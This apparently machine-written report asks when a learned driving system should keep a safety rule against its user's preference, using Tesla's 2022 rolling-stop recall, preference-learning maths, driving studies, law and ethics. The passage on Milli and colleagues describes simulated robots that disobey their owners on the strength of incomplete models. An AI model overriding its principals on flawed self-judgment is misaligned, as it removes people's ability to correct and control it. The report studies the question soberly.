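# When a learned system should follow a safety rule rather than its user's preference

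## Rolling stops and the conflict between users' preferences and safety rules

In a rolling stop, a driver slows at a stop sign but drives on without stopping completely. In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because their software was designed to make rolling stops if the owner chose a setting that allowed them. As in this case, wherever designers build a system to suit its user, the user may prefer behaviour that breaks a safety rule (a rule set by law or by the designer to protect people from harm), and that rule may protect people other than the user.

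### The recall of January 2022

The cars ran a test version of the driver-assistance software that Tesla sells as "Full Self-Driving", or FSD. Tesla released the rolling-stop function to a small group of early users on October 20, 2020. Fifteen months later it set out how the function worked in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the form on which a manufacturer notifies the US regulator of a defect. A car would roll through a stop sign only if seven conditions held together:

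1. the owner had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings;
2. the car was approaching an all-way stop, a junction where traffic from every side faces a stop sign;
3. it was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h);
4. it detected no "relevant" moving cars near the junction;
5. it detected no "relevant" pedestrians or cyclists there;
6. visibility on the approach was sufficient;
7. every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

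The car rolled through at 0.1 to 5.6 mph if all seven conditions held, and otherwise came to a complete stop.

The first condition makes this a case about preferences. A driving profile lets the user choose how cautious or assertive the car is, and Tesla had offered three (Chill, Average and Assertive) since October 2021. Accounts differ on which of them allowed rolling stops. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reported that drivers had to opt in to Assertive. But *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* (Nedelea, 2022) reproduced Tesla's own descriptions, in which both Average and Assertive "may perform rolling stops". Tesla's wording is the better evidence. It also means that an owner who picked Average because she wanted a medium following distance got a car that might illegally roll through stop signs, so her choice is weak evidence of whether she wanted it to do that.

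The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), met Tesla on January 10 and 19, 2022 to discuss the function. Tesla decided on a recall on January 20 and filed the report a week later. It disabled the function with an over-the-air update, firmware 2021.44.30.15, which it planned to start sending out in early February. According to Tesla's support page for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, the recall also covered cars in Canada.

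Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in a Twitter reply quoted by Claims Journal that "there were no safety issues". He said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians. In the recall report, however, Tesla gave a maximum speed nearly three times as high and conceded that entering the junction without a complete stop "may increase the risk of collision". Tesla also told owners in its letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had decided a safety defect existed. That wording is partly standard for recalls and should not be read as a confession.

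Tesla also reported that it knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths connected with the function. This is weaker evidence than fifteen months without an accident would suggest, because most of the recalled cars can have had the function for only about four months. About 2,000 cars were testing FSD in the third quarter of 2021 and nearly 60,000 by late January 2022, according to CBS News' *Tesla Recall*, an Associated Press report. People can still argue over whether the recall was justified, because no harm is known and the record is too short to show that the function was safe.

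Trouble with stop signs continued after Tesla disabled the function. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the FSD Beta software, and Fortune (2023) reported that the recall notice again listed failure to come to a complete stop among its examples. Tesla has since brought back assertive profiles.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

Four parties have a stake in a stop sign of this kind. The user is the person whose preferences the system serves, which in the recalled cars was the owner at the wheel. Rolling through saves the user roughly two or three seconds per sign and makes the ride slightly smoother. A car that brakes from speed *v* to rest and then accelerates back to *v*, both at a rate *a*, takes 2*v*/*a* seconds and covers a distance of *v*²/*a*. A car that rolls on at *v* covers the same distance in *v*/*a* seconds, so it saves *v*/*a*. At Tesla's ceiling of 5.6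 mph, or 2.5 metres per second, and with gentle braking and acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the saving is 1.25 seconds, plus the time the stopped car would have stood at the line.

The third party is anyone, such as a pedestrian, whom the system puts at risk and who did not choose its settings. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that towns commonly place four-way stop signs to protect children at junctions that have no crossing guard. He also questioned the word "relevant" in Tesla's conditions, asking what would happen if the software decided that a child crossing the street was not relevant. Conditions 4 and 5 protect a child only if the car detects her and classifies her correctly. A full stop depends less on that, because it gives the software another second or two to find her and gives her the same time to notice the car.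 Musk's defence, that the car rolled only when nobody was there, holds only if the software reliably detects people who are there.

Other drivers are third parties too, as are passengers who had no say in the settings, and both can be harmed when a car with a driver-assistance system fails to stop. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a July 2025 crash in New Jersey in which a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a sign and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The Civic's 82-year-old driver died, and the Tesla's driver and three passengers went to hospital. Tesla's filing with NHTSA listed the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". Police were still investigating when Lambert wrote, and he reported nothing to connect the crash with a driving profile or a deliberate rolling stop.

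The designer, here Tesla, decides which behaviours a user can choose. The regulator acts for people who are not present when the owner selects a setting. NHTSA said in its statement on the recall that federal law forbids selling vehicles with defects that pose unreasonable risks, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". The feature could therefore be a defect even though the software worked as intended and the owner had asked for it. When a system refuses to act on a preference, as the updated Teslas did, it overrules the user, who can still take over, for instance by pressing the accelerator.

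### How a system can learn to roll

Tesla specified each condition under which its 2022 rolling-stop function would operate, then let owners turn it on. A system that learns from people can learn to roll through stops without anyone deciding that it should.

A trajectory is the path and speed of a vehicle over a few seconds, and the planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the trajectory. As a car nears a stop sign, its planner might compare a trajectory that comes to a full stop at the line with another that slows to 5 mph and keeps going. How the planner scores the two determines whether the car stops.

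Preference learning is one way to get the scores. It means fitting a model of what a person likes from their choices, ratings or behaviour. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, worked with choices between pairs. Each item of data is a pair (*s*⁺, *s*⁻), in which *s*⁺ is the trajectory that the person preferred and *s*⁻ the one that she turned down. The aim of the fitting is a score *r* such that

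*r*(*s*⁺) > *r*(*s*⁻) for every pair.

Suppose a driver watches the two stop-sign trajectories and picks the rolling stop. The model must then give the rolling stop the higher score. Her choice reflects the two or three seconds she would save, but it reflects the risk to a pedestrian who might have stepped out only if she happened to consider it. More comparisons from the same driver won't fix this, because they also record only her preferences.

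Karagulle and colleagues at the University of Michigan and the Toyota Research Institute motivate their method with the example of rolling stops, which drivers may sometimes prefer even though an autonomous car should always stop completely. They therefore require a learned model to rank a trajectory that follows the rule above one that breaks it, even when the training data contain few violations. An ordinary model trained only on people's preferences among lawful trajectories has no information about where an unlawful one belongs in the ranking, and may well rank it first. A designer therefore can't reliably avoid the problem by showing people only lawful trajectories.

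Imitation learning can also produce rolling stops, without the user choosing them. Engineers train the system to copy recorded human behaviour, so if the recorded drivers mostly slow to a crawl at stop signs, a system that copies them faithfully will too. In August 2023, Musk test-drove version 12 of Tesla's FSD on a live stream. According to Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, Musk explained that no line of code made the car stop at a stop sign and that the system had learned from videos recorded by Teslas on the road. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and sat beside him, said that according to Tesla's data, only 0.5 percent of people actually stop at stop signs.

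Notebookcheck, a technology site, reported that this figure was corrected during the same drive: 0.5 percent is the share of drivers who come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs. A driver who stops fully nine times in ten would therefore count among the other 99.5 percent. An imitation learner's behavior depends on how many of the recorded stops were complete, and neither version of the statistic gives that number. The drive still supports the worry, though. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it, yet at one junction the car slowed, crossed the painted line and went on without stopping.

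### Supervised and driverless systems

Legal responsibility for a rolling stop depends on whether a human has to watch the road. In a supervised system, the human driver must do so and is legally responsible, while a driverless system has no human in that role. US regulators use a finer scale of numbered levels. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes driver assistance as "You drive, you monitor". At Level 3, the system drives but a person must stay available to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the engaged system is fully responsible for the driving within a limited service area. Despite its misleading name, "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) in the cars Tesla sells is a Level 2 system, as Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* noted in 2026, so it is supervised.

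In 2022, two bodies of law applied to rolling stops. State traffic law covered the driver, who could be ticketed. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, told the Associated Press that it knew of no state where a rolling stop is legal. Federal vehicle-safety law covered Tesla, which had built the rolling-stop function. An owner who chose a profile that allowed rolling stops was accepting some legal risk herself as well as imposing risk on others.

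A driverless car has no driver to cite, so California directs notices of traffic violations to the manufacturer. Police may issue a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" to the manufacturer when an autonomous vehicle commits a moving violation, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says the officer leaves the notice where the car's registration papers are kept. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send it to the department, or 24 if the officer judged that the driving put others in clear danger of injury. The department investigates and may restrict, suspend or revoke the operating permit if the manufacturer cannot fix the fault, according to The Washington Times (2026).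 The newspaper gives the starting date as July 1, 2026, but the Assembly's paper gives it as January 1.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* takes a similar approach. A "user-in-charge" is a person who sits in position to control an authorised self-driving car but is not controlling it. Under the Act, this person does not, in defined circumstances, commit an offence through the way the car drives. According to the law firm SHMA, each such car must instead have an authorised self-driving entity that answers for its driving. The official text marks the user's immunity as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force.

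These rules affect whether users are penalized when a car breaks traffic law to suit their preferences. A driver who likes rolling stops in a supervised car may have to pay the fine. A passenger who wants a driverless taxi to hurry has no such reason for restraint, because the company receives the notice. The risk to a child at the crossing is the same in both cases if the car behaves the same way.

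### Three kinds of conflict

Only some of the many disagreements between users and designers resemble the one over stop signs. Asking who would be hurt if the system followed the user's preference helps identify them.

Sometimes a user's preference puts other people at risk. A rolling stop, for example, saves the driver a few seconds, but pedestrians and other motorists bear much of the added risk without having agreed to it. Even a well-informed driver cannot consent on their behalf.

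Sometimes the user is the only person at risk, as when a car refuses to move until its sole occupant has fastened her seat belt. She may find this irritating, and she can say with some justice that the risk is hers to take. A designer who insists on the seat belt has to defend paternalism, the practice of restricting people for their own good, and that requires a different argument, which has a long history.

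Some defaults protect no one. For example, a designer may set a car to pull away gently on an empty road because most customers seemed to like it. If an owner prefers a brisker start, within the speed limit, the designer has little reason to refuse.

Some real settings are harder to classify. Tesla's three profiles varied following distance and the frequency of lane changes as well as rolling stops. Following distance and lane changes are matters of taste within limits, but Axios' *Your Tesla could drive like a jerk* (2022) pointed out that following closely and changing lanes frequently tend to be more dangerous whoever is driving. A short gap endangers the people in the car ahead as well as the user. A preference that puts other people at real risk should be treated like the rolling stop, even if the menu presents it as a question of style. The rest of this report covers conflicts with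 rules that protect other people.

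## Finding out what users prefer and where it breaks a rule

A designer who wants to know whether users would like their car to roll through stop signs can watch how they drive, ask them, or show them two trajectories and see which one they pick. These methods often give different answers. Driving records are plentiful, but they reflect traffic and inattention as well as preference. People can explain their reasons in an interview, though many describe their own driving inaccurately. A choice between two trajectories comes closest to what preference learning needs, but it covers only the options the designer thought to offer.

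### What drivers do at stop signs

The Federal Highway Administration's *Leveraging the Second Strategic Highway Research Program Naturalistic Driving Study* (2017) gives the most detailed count. Volunteers drove as usual in cars fitted with cameras and sensors, and the study identified 411 crossings of four rural Pennsylvania junctions where a minor road with stop signs met a main road with a speed limit above 50 mph. Half the cars with usable speed data reached 0 mph, but more than four in five stopped if any speed under 6 mph counts as a stop. Nearly a third therefore had a lowest speed between 0 and 6 mph, about the range in which Tesla's function rolled.

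Other counts relied on human judgment. For *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, Feest sorted passing cars in Berkeley in the 1960s into full stops, rolling stops, "half stops" and no stops. For *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults* (2023), Basulto-Elias, Hallmark and colleagues had coders classify how drivers aged 65 to 90 approached stop signs in Omaha, Nebraska. Journalists filmed five junctions for NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads*.

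| Place and source | Sample | What counted as a full stop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Pennsylvania, Federal Highway Administration | 396 crossings with speed data | 0 mph | 49.7% |
| Same crossings | 396 | under 3 mph | 65.9% |
| Same crossings | 396 | under 6 mph | 82.3% |
| Berkeley, cross traffic present, Feest | 72 cars | observer's judgement | 78% |
| Berkeley, no cross traffic | 169 cars | observer's judgement | 15% |
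| Omaha, Basulto-Elias and colleagues | 2,596 approaches by 68 drivers | speed of about zero near the line | 37% |
| Connecticut, NBC Connecticut | over 2,300 vehicles | judged from video | about 24% |

Cross traffic explains much of the spread. Feest's two Berkeley figures come from the same small study and differ by a factor of five. He also cites a 1934 count by Floyd Allport, who found that 75.5 percent of cars stopped fully because he included only cars that met cross traffic. In Pennsylvania, the median car slowed to 4 mph when there was neither cross traffic nor a queue, and stopped when there were both. A single compliance rate therefore depends as much on how busy the road was as on the drivers.

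Drivers in Berkeley were also more likely to stop fully with a passenger (21 percent) than alone (10 percent). The share of full stops rose with better views of the cross street, from 11 percent at the sign with the poorest view to 20 percent at the sign with the best. Feest thought this was because a driver with a poor view has to move well past the sign before she can see anything, which makes stopping at the line feel pointless.

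The Pennsylvania figures are also limited because they describe very few people. Thirty-one drivers made the 411 crossings, but one made 130 and the five most frequent made 72 percent. The table is consistent with Tesla's figure of 0.5 percent, which counts only drivers who stop fully at *every* sign.

None of these counts measures a preference. Feest separated conforming, which requires only that the wheels stop, from complying, which also requires that the driver knows of the rule and intends to follow it. A driver who stops because a lorry is crossing in front of her conforms, whatever she thinks of stop signs. Violations can also be unintended, because some drivers overlook the sign and others, Feest suspected, wrongly believe they have made a full stop.

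Some evidence suggests that many drivers roll through stop signs by choice. In Pennsylvania, drivers who rolled spent 74.5 percent of the time before their slowest point scanning the crossing road, against 39.2 percent for those who stopped completely. They seem to check early so that they can keep moving. The glance data are imperfect, though, because coders had to infer glances from head movements alone in the 17.3 percent of crossings where the driver wore sunglasses. A driver can also scan carefully and still be following a habit that she would not want a machine to copy. Engineers who train on recorded driving can leave such habits out. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the recorded drive as the example at a stop sign only where the driver stopped completely.

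### What drivers say

Interviews show that some users want the rolling stop. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla users complained about the full stops that the regulator had required. One called rolling stops a "natural normal thing to do" in some places. Another said that "almost everyone does rolling stops" at a clear junction and reported using the system less now. These users had volunteered to test unfinished driving software, so their interviews can't show how common the preference is among car buyers.

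Questionnaires about stop signs are less reliable. Before the Pennsylvania drives began, participants reported how often they failed to stop fully and how much they thought it raised their risk of a crash. Those who said they "never" or "rarely" did it were no less likely to roll through a stop sign than those who admitted to it. Drivers who rated rolling as highly risky were more likely to roll than those who rated it a medium risk, by a factor of 7 to 14 depending on the speed threshold used to define a stop. The size of that factor means little, because the comparison used only the 79 crossings without other traffic and the difference disappeared when a stop was defined as 0 mph. The Federal Highway Administration suspected that people had told researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Users who are asked whether their car should obey the law can be expected to do the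 same.

### How people want a car to drive them

An accurate record of how someone drives may still be a poor guide to how she wants a machine to drive her. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each participant first drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow car or turning at a traffic light. On a later day, she rode as a passenger while the simulated car performed some of the same tasks in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and her own. The researchers did not tell her that one style was hers. To keep her from recognising it, they changed the scenery and smoothed out the wobbles caused by the simulator's steering.

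Participants rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers used measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at a junction to score how defensive each style was. On average, people preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own (*p* = .012), and 9 of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task.

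On each task, 80 to 93 percent of participants preferred the driving style they believed was closest to their own, and the defensiveness of their preferred style correlated at .86 with that of the style they thought was theirs. Yet 46 to 67 percent misidentified their own style, and the correlation between their perceived and actual styles was only .40. A user who asks for a car that "drives like me" may therefore be asking for one that drives more cautiously than she does.

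The result is weaker than its *p*-value suggests. The test treated about sixty choices as separate observations although they came from 15 people, and the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one of the other two, some participants had driven more defensively than any style they could choose, and the average choice was more aggressive than the average participant's own driving. Basu and colleagues also point out that they learned only which of a few styles people liked best, and that the simulator did not move, which may have reduced participants' sense of speed.

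Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, used a simulator that did move, and found more variety. They trained a neural network on the driving of 30 people, so that it could represent a person's style as a point in a three-dimensional space. One direction in that space corresponded to aggressiveness, as people had rated their own driving on a questionnaire scored from 11 to 55. In a second study, 24 new participants drove on a two-lane highway and then rode in a car that imitated them, one that drove as if they had scored 15 points higher, and one that drove as if they had scored 15 points lower. (A fourth version kept the aggressiveness the same and varied other habits.)

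Of the 24 participants, more than 20 percent (at least five people) preferred the aggressive car to the imitation, and more than 25 percent (at least seven) preferred the cautious one. Conscientious people tended to favour the cautious car. People who described themselves as fast drivers rated the aggressive car as more intelligent, competent and trustworthy than the imitation, contrary to earlier findings that aggressive drivers want something calmer. Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they tested many correlations, so some may be due to chance.

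For a designer looking for broken rules, the most useful figures in *MAVERIC* are participants' average speeds on a highway with a 55 mph limit, which rose from 54.5 mph at the cautious end of the learned scale to 78.6 mph at the aggressive end. A setting that seems to control driving style therefore partly controls speeding, and someone who prefers the aggressive setting may be choosing to speed without having thought of it as an offence.

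Neither experiment included a stop sign, and nobody can get hurt in a simulator. Together they suggest that counts of rolling stops overstate how many users want their car to roll, while a minority may want it to break rules more boldly than they do themselves. Passengers can notice the lack of a stop that they would skip as drivers. One participant in *Driving Style*, riding in an automated vehicle, noticed that it "didn't stop, it just went" at a junction, even though this person knew that nothing was coming.

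### Choosing between two trajectories

People describe their preferences badly, so researchers often show them two trajectories and ask which they prefer. The inequality used by Karagulle and colleagues, *r*(*s*⁺) > *r*(*s*⁻), requires the chosen trajectory to score higher than the rejected one in every comparison. But people contradict themselves, and if a driver shown the same pair twice picks the rolling stop on Monday and the full stop on Tuesday, no score can satisfy both inequalities.

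The Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952, replaces the strict inequality with a probability. Each trajectory has a score *r*, and the chance that a person picks *A* over *B* is

*P*(*A* over *B*) = exp(*r*(*A*)) / [exp(*r*(*A*)) + exp(*r*(*B*))].

Only the difference between the scores matters: the odds of picking *A* are exp(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)) to 1. Equal scores give even odds.

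Suppose a driver compares a rolling stop with a smooth full stop at an empty junction 20 times and picks the rolling stop 15 times. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap between the scores is ln 3, or 1.10. If the smooth full stop has a score of 0, the rolling stop has a score of 1.10. She also compares the smooth full stop with an abrupt one and picks the smooth one 16 times out of 20. Those odds are 4 to 1, which gives the abrupt stop a score of −1.39. The model can now predict the result of a comparison she never made. The odds that she picks the rolling stop over the abrupt one are 3 × 4 = 12 to 1, a probability of 92 percent.

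With only twenty comparisons, the estimated gap of 1.10 is less precise than this arithmetic implies. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.1, so the driver's true chance of picking the rolling stop could be anywhere from 52 to 89 percent.

The model also goes wrong if it lacks an input for something the driver cares about. When a pedestrian is at the kerb, for example, she might pick the rolling stop only 2 times out of 20. A model that ignores pedestrians combines these with the earlier 20 choices, counts 17 rolling stops in 40, and gives the rolling stop a score of −0.30. That score implies a mild preference for full stops, but she usually picks the rolling stop when no pedestrian is there and the full stop when one is.

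A subtler problem is that consistent choices count as strong preferences. If a driver picks the rolling stop every time, merely because she would rather save two seconds, the gap grows without limit as the model fits her choices more closely. A driver who cares a great deal but wavers produces a small gap. A large gap is therefore no evidence that the user would lose much if the system overruled her.

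### Which preferences appear in crashes

Crash records help show which of these preferences deserve attention first. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, sorted the driver errors behind more than 5,000 police-reported crashes. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), errors of "planning and deciding" contributed to about 40 percent. This category covers drivers' choices, such as driving too fast or too close to the car ahead, rather than failing to see a hazard or losing control.

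Mueller, the lead researcher, gave the breakdown in slides for a later talk, *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (2022). Speeding accounts for 23 percent of crashes, illegal manoeuvres for 15, following too closely for 3 and other aggressive driving for 3. The total is 41 percent rather than 44 because some crashes involved more than one of these. A designer who worries only about stop signs may therefore overlook a preference for speed, which is likely to matter more.

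The study is better known for the claim that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third of crashes. The researchers got that figure by adding the 23 percent of crashes caused by perception errors alone (a different 23 percent from the one for speeding) to another 10 percent that involved incapacitated drivers, such as drunk or sleeping ones. They assumed that every vehicle was self-driving, with perfect sensors and systems that never failed, and that the cars would prevent all of those crashes and none of the rest, as if they made the same decisions about risk that people do.

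So the one-third figure is the result of a thought experiment, not a forecast. Cars that kept to the speed limit and left longer gaps could prevent more crashes, and cars with imperfect sensors would prevent fewer. The 5,471 crashes in Mueller's sample also date from 2005–2007, before most drivers carried a smartphone, so distraction may well cause a larger share of crashes today. The sample covers only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which at least one vehicle needed towing and someone called the emergency medical services.

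IIHS concluded that designers must put safety ahead of riders' preferences when the two conflict. The crash data support part of the case for this by showing that drivers' deliberate choices contribute to many crashes. But the data can't show that the same people would ask a car to make the same choices when they are passengers, and the experiment by Basu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they would.

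### Listing the preferences that break a rule

A designer can combine these kinds of evidence into a list of conflicts. The procedure below uses each kind for what it does well.

1. **Turn each rule into a test of a trajectory.** "Stop" needs a speed, a duration and a place. *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025), for instance, treats a vehicle as stopped at 0.5 metres per second (1.1 mph) or less, for at least half a second in total. General resemblance to human driving won't do instead. As *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, a rolling stop can score well on a standard measure of trajectory error and still be a violation.

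2. **Run the tests on recorded driving.** Count violations separately for junctions with and without cross traffic, queues and pedestrians, and check that a handful of drivers don't supply most of the data. A rule that people often break when nothing forces them to obey it is a candidate for the list.

3. **Offer people the violation.** Show them a lawful and an unlawful trajectory in the same situation, from the passenger's seat and in simulation, where nobody is at risk. Karagulle and colleagues gave their eight participants only lawful trajectories, which suits the study of lawful tastes but can't reveal how many people would choose to roll.

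4. **Compare the violation with the best lawful alternative.** The driver in the numerical example strongly preferred rolling to an abrupt stop and only moderately preferred it to a smooth one. If she were indifferent between the rolling stop and a smooth full stop, her complaint would be about the braking, and the designer could meet it without breaking any rule.

5. **Test the style settings at their extremes.** Move every setting or learned scale as far as it will go and run the tests from step 1 again. This would catch a scale like the one in *MAVERIC*, on which greater aggressiveness brought speeds more than 20 mph above the limit.

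6. **Record who would get hurt, and how often that kind of behaviour appears in crashes.** For speeding, the insurers' study supplies a share. For rolling stops it doesn't, because "illegal manoeuvres" covers many offences besides. The designer should enter that as unknown. A blank in the crash data is no reason to put the risk at zero.

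## Deciding whether the preference or the rule should win

A designer who has listed the preferences that break a rule still has to decide each case, and the rule should not win automatically. Five questions help, starting with the ones that are easiest to answer:

1. Who bears the risk if the system follows the preference?
2. If other people bear it, have they agreed to it?
3. Can the system recognise the safe exceptions better than the rule does?
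4. Do other people rely on drivers to keep the rule?
5. What happens when the same policy runs in a million cars?

If only the user is at risk, the preference may win, and the designer doesn't need to ask the remaining questions. The preference may also win if the other people at risk have knowingly accepted the risk, as adult passengers might accept a brisk ride. If strangers bear the risk and never agreed to it, the designer should keep the rule unless the answers to the remaining questions give a good reason to drop it.

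### Risk to people who never agreed to it

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to act on their opinions "so long as it is at their own risk and peril". He thought society may restrain acts that harm others "without justifiable cause", and must do so in the more important cases. His principle would let a driver race her own car around her own field, but it would not protect a rolling stop on a public street, where much of the risk falls on anyone who might be crossing.

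Most rolling stops harm nobody, though, and all driving puts pedestrians at some risk. If any risk to others were enough to forbid an act, nobody could drive to the shops. Mill's principle therefore allows society to regulate rolling stops, but it does not establish that requiring a full stop is the right regulation. Whether it is right depends on what counts as a justifiable cause. A pedestrian has reasons to accept ordinary driving, since lorries bring her food and drivers follow rules that limit the danger to her. She gets nothing in return for the extra risk of a rolling stop. Drivers might, because each could accept the risk from other people's rolling stops in exchange for permission to make them herself, but a child who walks to school cannot benefit from that exchange.

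In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the common assumption that an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences, or everyone's combined preferences, as fully as possible. They argue that a system should instead meet standards suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. An assistant may then promote its user's interests as long as it doesn't place unreasonable burdens on others. In one of their examples, self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road.

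Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a case where a majority of users is the wrong group to ask. Suppose researchers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The survey may measure users' enjoyment fairly, but it leaves out the copyright holders, who they suggest might hold a veto. They connect this veto to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which an acceptable principle is one that nobody could reasonably reject. A survey of car owners about rolling stops would similarly leave out pedestrians. In a footnote on face masks, an example even closer to the stop sign, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that if going without a mask spares one person an inconvenience but makes another severely ill, the second person's preference should weigh more.

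The argument is less decisive about stop signs than it first appears. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw their standards from social, legal and moral norms, which can disagree at a stop sign because the law requires a full stop while many drivers customarily roll through. Since they emphasize agreement, the natural way to choose between these norms is to ask who took part in making each one. That would favor the law, because legislatures answer, however imperfectly, to pedestrians as well as drivers, while drivers alone made the custom of rolling through.

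### Whether impatience counts

Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much good they do for everyone, can't dismiss the driver's wish so quickly, because her time counts too. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), the economist John Harsanyi argued that ethics should count a person's informed preferences, the ones she would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. A driver who rolls through four signs a day may believe she saves several minutes, when she saves about twelve seconds. If she would stop caring once she knew that, her preference for rolling is what Harsanyi called a mistaken preference.

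Harsanyi's account of habit is another reason to be careful with driving records. He separated preferences that people reach by deliberation from unreasoned ones, which grow stronger when the behaviour has satisfying effects. Rolling through a stop sign nearly always saves time and very rarely ends in a collision, so the habit would grow whether or not it was safe enough. A learned response can also spread to similar situations, so a driver who picks up the habit at an empty suburban junction may carry it to a junction beside a school.

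Better information won't remove every conflict between a user's preference and a safety rule. A driver may know exactly how little time she saves by rolling through a stop sign and how small the risk is, and still prefer to roll through because the risk falls mostly on someone else. Harsanyi argued that utilitarians should not count antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, at all, because goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite.

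Impatience isn't antisocial in this sense. The driver wants to get home and has nothing against pedestrians, and the danger to them is a side effect. A designer who excluded every wish with a dangerous side effect would have to exclude the wish to drive at all. So impatience belongs in the sum, and it should be overridden only if other people's interest in staying unhurt is greater. But an owner who wants her car to crowd cyclists because she dislikes them has an antisocial preference, and on Harsanyi's view it should count for nothing.

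### Whether the car can recognise a safe exception

A stop sign is crude because it requires a stop at three in the morning as well as at the end of the school day, and a car with good sensors might be able to tell the difference. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for when someone should follow a directive instead of her own judgment. A directive normally has authority over her if she would better comply with the reasons that already apply to her by following it than by weighing them herself.

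These reasons include moral ones. A driver already has reason to avoid hitting anyone and to get home. When a van is parked near the corner, she may misjudge whether a child is behind it. If such errors are common or serious enough, she does better by stopping every time, even though many of the stops are unnecessary. Raz held that the directive should then replace her own weighing of the reasons it covers, rather than count as one more reason. If she reconsiders the stop sign at each junction, she will again make the errors it was meant to prevent.

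But the test can favour the car. Raz thought that authority varies with expertise, so that a government might have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on drug safety. A car that looks in every direction at once and never gets distracted might be the expert at a junction. Whether it is depends on how often it wrongly concludes that the way is clear, which has to be measured.

The car needs more than good sensors. According to IIHS, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 after its automated system at first struggled to identify her at the side of the road. The system then failed to predict that she would cross in front of the vehicle and failed to make the right evasive manoeuvre. A crash from 2018 doesn't show how often today's systems make these errors, but a car that decides when to skip a stop still has to get all three steps right.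 Prediction may well be the hardest when the person at the kerb is a small child.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied the related question of when a robot should follow its owner's order and when it should act on its own estimate of what she wants. In their model, each action has a list of features φ, the owner gives these features weights θ, and the action is worth θ·φ to her. She knows the weights but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot has to infer the weights from her orders.

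If the robot's model is correct, the best policy based on such estimates does at least as well on average as blind obedience, and better when the owner makes mistakes. The gain comes entirely from the times the robot disobeys, and an incomplete model can turn it into a loss. Suppose a passenger tells her car to wait because she has seen a child behind a van, but the car's model of her includes only her preferences for speed and smoothness. Waiting is worse for both, so the car treats her order as a mistake and drives on. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience for the time being.

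That advice doesn't support obeying a driver who wants to roll through a stop sign. The model includes only the robot and the one human it serves, so it leaves out pedestrians. But the finding about missing features does apply here. A car that decides for itself when a stop is pointless relies on its model of the junction, and if the model omits a danger, the car will wrongly judge that it can skip the stop safely. Obeying the sign is therefore the cautious choice. In Milli and colleagues' own example of proper deference, an owner takes over because her car is going too fast in snow. She is asking for more caution, which a designer can grant much more freely than a request for less.

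A system can refuse an order and still help the user. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that receive unsafe commands, includes a scenario in which a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate heavier than its rated capacity. The robot can lift it anyway, refuse and express concern, or refuse and offer to bring a dolly. Similarly, a driving system can obey a stop sign and still help the user by coming to a full stop smoothly and starting again promptly.

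### People who rely on the rule

A full stop is also a signal. A pedestrian who sees a car stop has some evidence that its driver will let her cross, and drivers at an all-way stop work out whose turn it is partly from who stopped first. If many cars slow to 4 mph and some of them then keep going, she can infer much less from seeing a car slow down.

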